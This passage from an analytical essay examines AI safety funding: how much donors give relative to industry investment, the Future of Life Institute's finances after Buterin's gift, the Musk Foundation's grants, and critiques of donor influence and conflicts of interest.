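2026: $1.8 billion ÷ $725 billion = 0.25%

Donors therefore gave safety about $1.20 for every $1,000 these companies invested in 2025, and about $2.50 in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because much of the companies' spending goes to serving customers rather than making AI more capable. It also leaves out the companies' safety teams. But even if only a tenth of the 2026 investment went into developing new models, donors would still be giving safety $25 for every $1,000 spent on that development.

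Safety is still neglected by this measure, but a new donor's $10 million would achieve less than Musk's could in 2015, since it would now add only about half of one percent to the year's giving. Coefficient's staff also write that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that their own impact is limited mainly by a lack of staff time. People who can start or run good projects may now be harder to find than donors to fund them.

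### FLI after Buterin's gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch. This was almost 67 times what Musk had pledged. FLI calls the gift unconditional and says Buterin has no part in its decisions.

FLI soon gave away or lost most of the money. Its *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 record net assets of $537 million at the start of 2022. During that year FLI gave away $372.7 million and lost $150.8 million on its investments, ending with $11.6 million.

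Some of the $372.7 million apparently went to a related organisation, the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora's online profile, *Future of Life Institute*, lists a $162.6 million grant to set Lightcone up. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but FLI had only $5.1 million at the start of 2025 and made $26.7 million in grants that year. The grant was much more likely part of the 2022 payout.

Lightcone now pays for nearly everything the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $45.2 million from Lightcone and about $37,000 from all other donors combined. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. FLI reports on its website that it has received more than 1,800 donations since its founding, but by 2025 these hardly mattered to its budget.

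This makes FLI unusually independent, because it doesn't have to please a company, a government or a living donor. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* rules out gifts from Big Tech and from any company trying to build AGI, and names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as examples. But it also means that no donor can put pressure on FLI by threatening to withdraw funding. If FLI's five directors made a serious mistake, Buterin could do little about it, since he attached no conditions to his gift that a court could enforce.

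### From research grants to advocacy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first became known for its research competition, but many people now know it for the pause letter and its grades for AI companies. Its spending has also changed, though not as simply as its reputation has. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are from its *Audited Financial Statements*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | $9.2 million | $7.3 million | $26.7 million |
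| Marketing and communications | $1.0 million | $1.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Payroll | $2.6 million | $3.6 million | $5.0 million |
| All spending | $16.3 million | $17.4 million | $46.2 million |
| Grants as a share of spending | 56% | 42% | 58% |

FLI's spending on marketing grew sixfold in two years, and in 2025 FLI spent more on marketing than on its own staff. But it is still a grant-maker, since grants took about the same share of its spending in 2025 as in 2023.

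Not all grants pay for research, however. In 2023 FLI gave €365,000 to The Future Society, a policy group, about 18% of the group's budget according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. FLI's accounts for 2025 don't list its grantees, so outsiders can't tell from them how much went to scientists and how much to campaigners.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general support. It praised the Puerto Rico conference, but doubted that FLI's planned news service would improve press coverage or that a planned campaign against investment in nuclear weapons would change much. According to its list of grants, Open Philanthropy continued to give FLI between $100,000 and $250,000 a year until 2020.

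FLI has a reasonable argument for the change. Its grants budget for 2025 equals about ten days of Coefficient's giving in 2026, so another few million dollars for research would add little. Few other groups can afford to campaign for laws that the richest companies oppose. But a donor who gave to FLI in 2015 to support science would now also be supporting a political organisation, and might disagree with its politics.

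### What the Musk Foundation has given

The Musk Foundation lists developing safe AI to benefit humanity as one of its five purposes. It had assets of $14.7 billion at the end of 2024, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Donated $474 Million In 2024, Largely Towards Entities He Controls*. As of autumn 2026, its latest published tax filing covered 2024.

Grantable's *Musk Foundation* uses the foundation's filings to list its grants, which total $1.04 billion from 2020 to 2024. The only AI safety grant mentioned in reports on those filings is the $4 million to FLI in 2021, about 0.4% of the total. (Grantable puts the foundation's assets at only $463 million, probably because it uses the original value of the shares. The required payout for 2024, $446 million, is about 5% of $8.9 billion, which suggests that assets are closer to that figure.)

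In 2024 the Musk Foundation gave $474 million, of which $370 million went to The Foundation, a charity Musk set up to run schools in Texas. The ten largest recipients received $439 million in total, and none was an AI group. In 2023 The Foundation received $137 million of the $237 million that the Musk Foundation gave, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk’s Foundation Sent Most of Its Millions to His Entities* (2024).

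AI was a larger share of his giving in the early years. OpenAI could not yet accept tax-deductible gifts in 2016, so the Musk Foundation gave $10 million to YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, according to a *Guardian* investigation reposted by Socialism Or Your Money Back (2019). Brown wrote in *OpenAI* that the foundation had given more than $54 million in total over the previous 15 years, so this gift was nearly a fifth of it. The *Guardian* also reported that Max Tegmark had received $9 million from Musk for research at FLI. If that is right, Musk had by then paid $9 million of the $10 million he pledged in 2015.

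These three sums come to $23 million, but the true total could be higher. Since 2016 Musk has put roughly $175 million into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let a donor claim the tax deduction immediately and choose the final recipients later. The largest gift in the foundation's 2016 filing, $37.8 million, went to one at Vanguard, according to InfluenceWatch. The foundation's filings don't show where the money went next. Some of Musk's $38 million for OpenAI may have come from these accounts.

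Even if every dollar in them had gone to AI safety, the total would be under $200 million, or about 1.3% of what the foundation now holds. Spending 5% of its assets, or $735 million, on AI safety in 2026 would make the foundation the field's second-largest funder that year.

The foundation had reason to give away more. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, or to make up the shortfall the next year. The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) reported that the foundation was $41 million short in 2021 and $234 million short in 2022. The 2022 shortfall alone was more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024. In 2024 the foundation paid out slightly more than that year's minimum.

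"It is very difficult to give money away for the reality of goodness," Musk said in a podcast quoted in Newser's *Musk's $14B Charity Doesn't Have a Very Far Reach*. That is a fair point, and most large funders respond by hiring people. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety. The Musk Foundation had hired no staff when the *New York Times* examined it in 2024, and one of its three directors reported working six minutes a week, according to the copy of the article in Deccan Herald. The foundation also doesn't accept unsolicited proposals.

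The *Times* called Musk's philanthropy "largely self-serving". A kinder explanation is that he thinks he can do more for humanity by leaving his money in his companies, as his biographer Walter Isaacson reports. For AI, this explanation depends on xAI making people safer, and the evidence for that is poor.

### Did a few donors choose the problems?

Critics of the field object more to the influence a few rich people had over what researchers study than to how little Musk gave. On the figures above, Coefficient provided about 70% of the money in 2025. Applicants it turned down could try the remaining funders, who had about $150 million among them. When one donor is this dominant, researchers are likely to neglect the problems that donor overlooks.

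In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it is supposed to do and where. They say engineers can't test AGI this way, because it is supposed to do everything, and so can't deliver "safe AGI". They attribute the widespread desire to build it anyway to overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace back to early twentieth-century eugenics. They say that wealthy believers have paid to spread these ideas, and that AI companies talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid being held responsible for harming people now.

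The point about testing is good regardless of the history. Russell and his co-authors conceded something similar in 2015 about proving that a system is beneficial. The history is less useful for judging the risk. Whether machines could escape human control doesn't depend on what early supporters of the idea believed about heredity, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton came to worry about it after long careers in mainstream AI research.

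Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. FLI, with Buterin's money, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which is fairly close to their position. Donors who wanted safe AGI have ended up funding some of the people most opposed to building it soon.

They have also paid people to build it, which is stronger evidence for the critics. Musk funded OpenAI, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years, hoping to influence its approach to safety. Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round, in May 2021, names Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures) as other investors. Four of the funders in the table are therefore early investors in a leading AGI developer, or distribute such investors' money.

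### A community that trains and funds itself

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the field reproduces itself in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They concluded that its online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions support one another. Newcomers learn from the forums which problems matter, the forecasts make those problems look urgent, and prizes and jobs reward people for working on them. Members then carry the same ideas into companies, universities and government.

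In its announcement, Coefficient's staff cite shorter timelines for transformative AI as a reason to spend faster. They also announce $68 million for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and whose data many forecasters use, and direct newcomers to BlueDot Impact, a training programme that Coefficient supports. If twenty experts agree on a date after reading the same charts, their agreement is much weaker evidence than twenty separate estimates would be. This doesn't show that Epoch's measurements are wrong.

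Most scientific fields work a little like this. Cancer researchers train their successors, review one another's grants and believe that cancer is important. But they can also count deaths and compare treatments, so they can find out when they are wrong. Researchers who study a catastrophe that has not happened have much less evidence of this kind to correct them, so it matters more that some of the people judging their work come from outside the field.

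Outside experts reviewed the proposals for the 2015 grants, a defence that applies less well to grants made now. A typical Coefficient grant needs the approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He plans an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, so outside reviewers might well have supported the grant, and speed is valuable if AI is moving as fast as Coefficient thinks. But a funder that moves this quickly has fewer chances to hear from someone who rejects its assumptions.

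### Did the money draw attention from present harms?

If Moskovitz had not funded AI safety, he would probably have spent the money on his other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare. Very little of it would have gone to research on biased algorithms or the workers who label data, so donors to AI safety can hardly have taken money from that research.

Some of the newer money does fund work on effects that Gebru would recognise. In 2026 Coefficient opened a call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, and expected to spend $10 million to $30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That would be at most 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety that year.

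Attention is harder to measure, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran an experiment on it, published in 2025. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI. Those who read about existential risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about present harms than about existential risks. These results are evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction distract the public. They don't show whether the warnings distract legislators, who can pass a limited number of laws, or prize committees and journal editors.

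NEWS.am, summarising a story in *Politico*, reports that FLI influenced some of the most disputed parts of the EU's AI Act, and that Google and Microsoft were on the losing side. Some people in Brussels worried that FLI would draw attention to unlikely threats, but most thought it had been effective. FLI is also asking Germany to start negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Such weapons already exist, so in this case donors are paying for work on a present harm.

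### Would FLI criticise its own donors?

The best evidence against the charge that donors control FLI is that it gave Musk's company xAI an F in July 2026, even though Musk had paid for FLI's first programme and, according to Fortune, was still one of its advisers in 2022. FLI also now names xAI as a company whose money it refuses.

But by 2026 FLI risked little by criticising Musk, because it no longer needed him. Criticising a company in which one of its own directors has an interest would be a harder test. Tallinn has been a director since FLI's founding and led Anthropic's first large funding round. In the summer 2025 edition of the index, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Outside experts do the grading and Anthropic publishes more than most of its competitors, so the grade is not evidence of favouritism. But Tallinn's position does show why refusing a company's donations is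 not enough to make a donor-funded group independent of that company.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has been fairly open about Tallinn's role. In the 2024 edition of its *Finances* page, it named him as the one donor who influences its positions. FLI now says he votes as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four. The page mentions his donations but not his investment in Anthropic.

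Conflicts of this kind will probably become more common, because many of the people who can now afford to fund AI safety became rich by founding, joining or investing in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth roughly $200 billion in the spring of 2026, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation $2 billion, about eight times what it may give to AI safety this year. If it funds researchers who conclude that OpenAI should stop training its most capable models, and the company does so, the foundation may have much less to give away.
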